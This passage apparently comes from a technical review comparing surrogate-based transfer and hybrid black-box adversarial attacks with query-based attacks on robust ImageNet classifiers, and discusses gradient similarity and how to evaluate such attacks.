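| Swin-L | 0.51 → 8.94 | 1.26 → 12.55 | 1.25 → 4.40 | 8.65 | 25.98 |
| Mixed ensemble | 2.00 → 7.59 | 4.77 → 11.77 | 2.94 → 5.33 | – | 25.48 |

On Swin-L, ten steps of MI-FGSM on a robust surrogate did slightly better than 1,000 Square queries, without any feedback from the target. BASES increased the recovered share to 48%, compared with 33% for Square. On the less robust ResNet-18, however, Square beat every attack that used a surrogate, the best of which succeeded on 14.40% of images.

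The choice of surrogates may explain some of this difference. BASES used Swin-B, an unusually good surrogate for the larger Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L because all three models come from one research group and share a training method. But MI-FGSM also matched Square on both larger models without using Swin-B.

Most of BASES's success probably came from the surrogates' gradients rather than the target's feedback. If its robust ensemble contained only WideResNet-101-2 and Swin-B, and the other settings stayed the same, its 20 small updates could not have moved either model's weight by more than about 0.1 from its starting value of 0.5. Reporting the success rate after the first query would show how much the feedback added.

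The results for LGV, another transfer attack, suggest that success depends on the surrogate's robustness. LGV briefly retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects copies during the retraining. The retraining reduced WideResNet-101-2's robust accuracy to 0%, and LGV then succeeded on only 1.57% of images against Swin-L. GHOST makes small random changes to the same network without retraining it. Its copies kept 51.54% robust accuracy on average, and the attack succeeded on 8.16% of images. Both attacks started from the same weights, so architecture cannot explain the difference.

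These experiments give only a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from missing gradient information. On Swin-L, the success rates of Square and AutoAttack differ by 17.3 points, and BASES with robust surrogates closes 3.9 of them. The other 13.4 points may also come from missing gradient information, because the surrogates' gradients only approximate the target's. An attacker who ran both BASES and Square would have a combined success rate between 12.55% and 21.20%, depending on how many images both attacks succeed on. The upper bound is 82% of AutoAttack's success rate.

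### How similar the gradients are

To explain why robust surrogates work better on robust targets, Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's cross-entropy gradients, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even when the models' architectures and sizes were very different.

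Even a modest similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's would help an attacker. Suppose the two have a cosine similarity of 0.1 (an invented figure). By the formula for random directions, a query-only attacker would need about 1,500 directions, or 3,000 queries, to match that on a 224×224 image. But the errors in random estimates differ at every step and partly cancel out, while a surrogate's errors may stay much the same throughout the attack. The surrogate's advantage is therefore greatest when the attacker has few queries.

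The gradient comparison is consistent with the transfer results but does not prove that similar gradients caused them. Other properties that robust models share, such as smoother losses, could also help perturbations transfer. An average over images can hide large differences between them, and gradients that are similar at the original image may become less similar as the attack moves away from it. A stronger test would compare the gradients along the attack's path and check whether transfer succeeds on the images with the most similar gradients.

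### An ensemble with an undefended member

The mixed ensemble in the table combines a robust model with an undefended one to improve clean accuracy. It ranks second of the nine robust models by accuracy under AutoAttack. But when the surrogates were undefended, MI-FGSM and several other transfer attacks succeeded more often on the ensemble than on the much lower-ranked ResNets, and BASES had its highest success rate on any of the nine models, 4.77%.

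Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's undefended member shares weaknesses with the undefended surrogates. Their other results support this. With robust surrogates, MI-FGSM and BASES both did slightly worse on the ensemble than on Swin-L. LGV, whose retrained surrogates had lost their robustness, succeeded on 4.90% of images against the ensemble and 1.57% against Swin-L.

But BASES works better against the ensemble with robust surrogates than with undefended ones. An attacker who chose the better kind for each model would reach 11.77% on the ensemble and 12.55% on Swin-L, so the ensemble is not an easier target overall. Testing only with undefended surrogates would rank the two models in the wrong order.

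### Hybrid attacks in 2026

Recent tests of hybrid attacks sometimes use much weaker defences. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared several attacks with a limit of 100 queries per image. One of them, CG-Attack, learns a distribution of perturbations from surrogates. *BlackboxBench* describes it as keeping some of the learned parameters and updating the rest using the target's outputs.

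CG-Attack, which learns from a surrogate model, succeeded on 51.82% of images against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 and 31.10% against an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training. Among undefended models, it succeeded on 43.99% of images against a ResNet-50 but only 13% to 22% against five newer models. DIFAttack, which also uses a surrogate, likewise did better against both adversarially trained networks than against those five models.

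These two targets are therefore a poor guide to how hybrid attacks would perform on PGD-trained models. Earlier Inception networks remained vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks after ensemble adversarial training. A more useful test would run CG-Attack and DIFAttack with robust surrogates on current RobustBench models, and run Square and a white-box attack on the same images for comparison.
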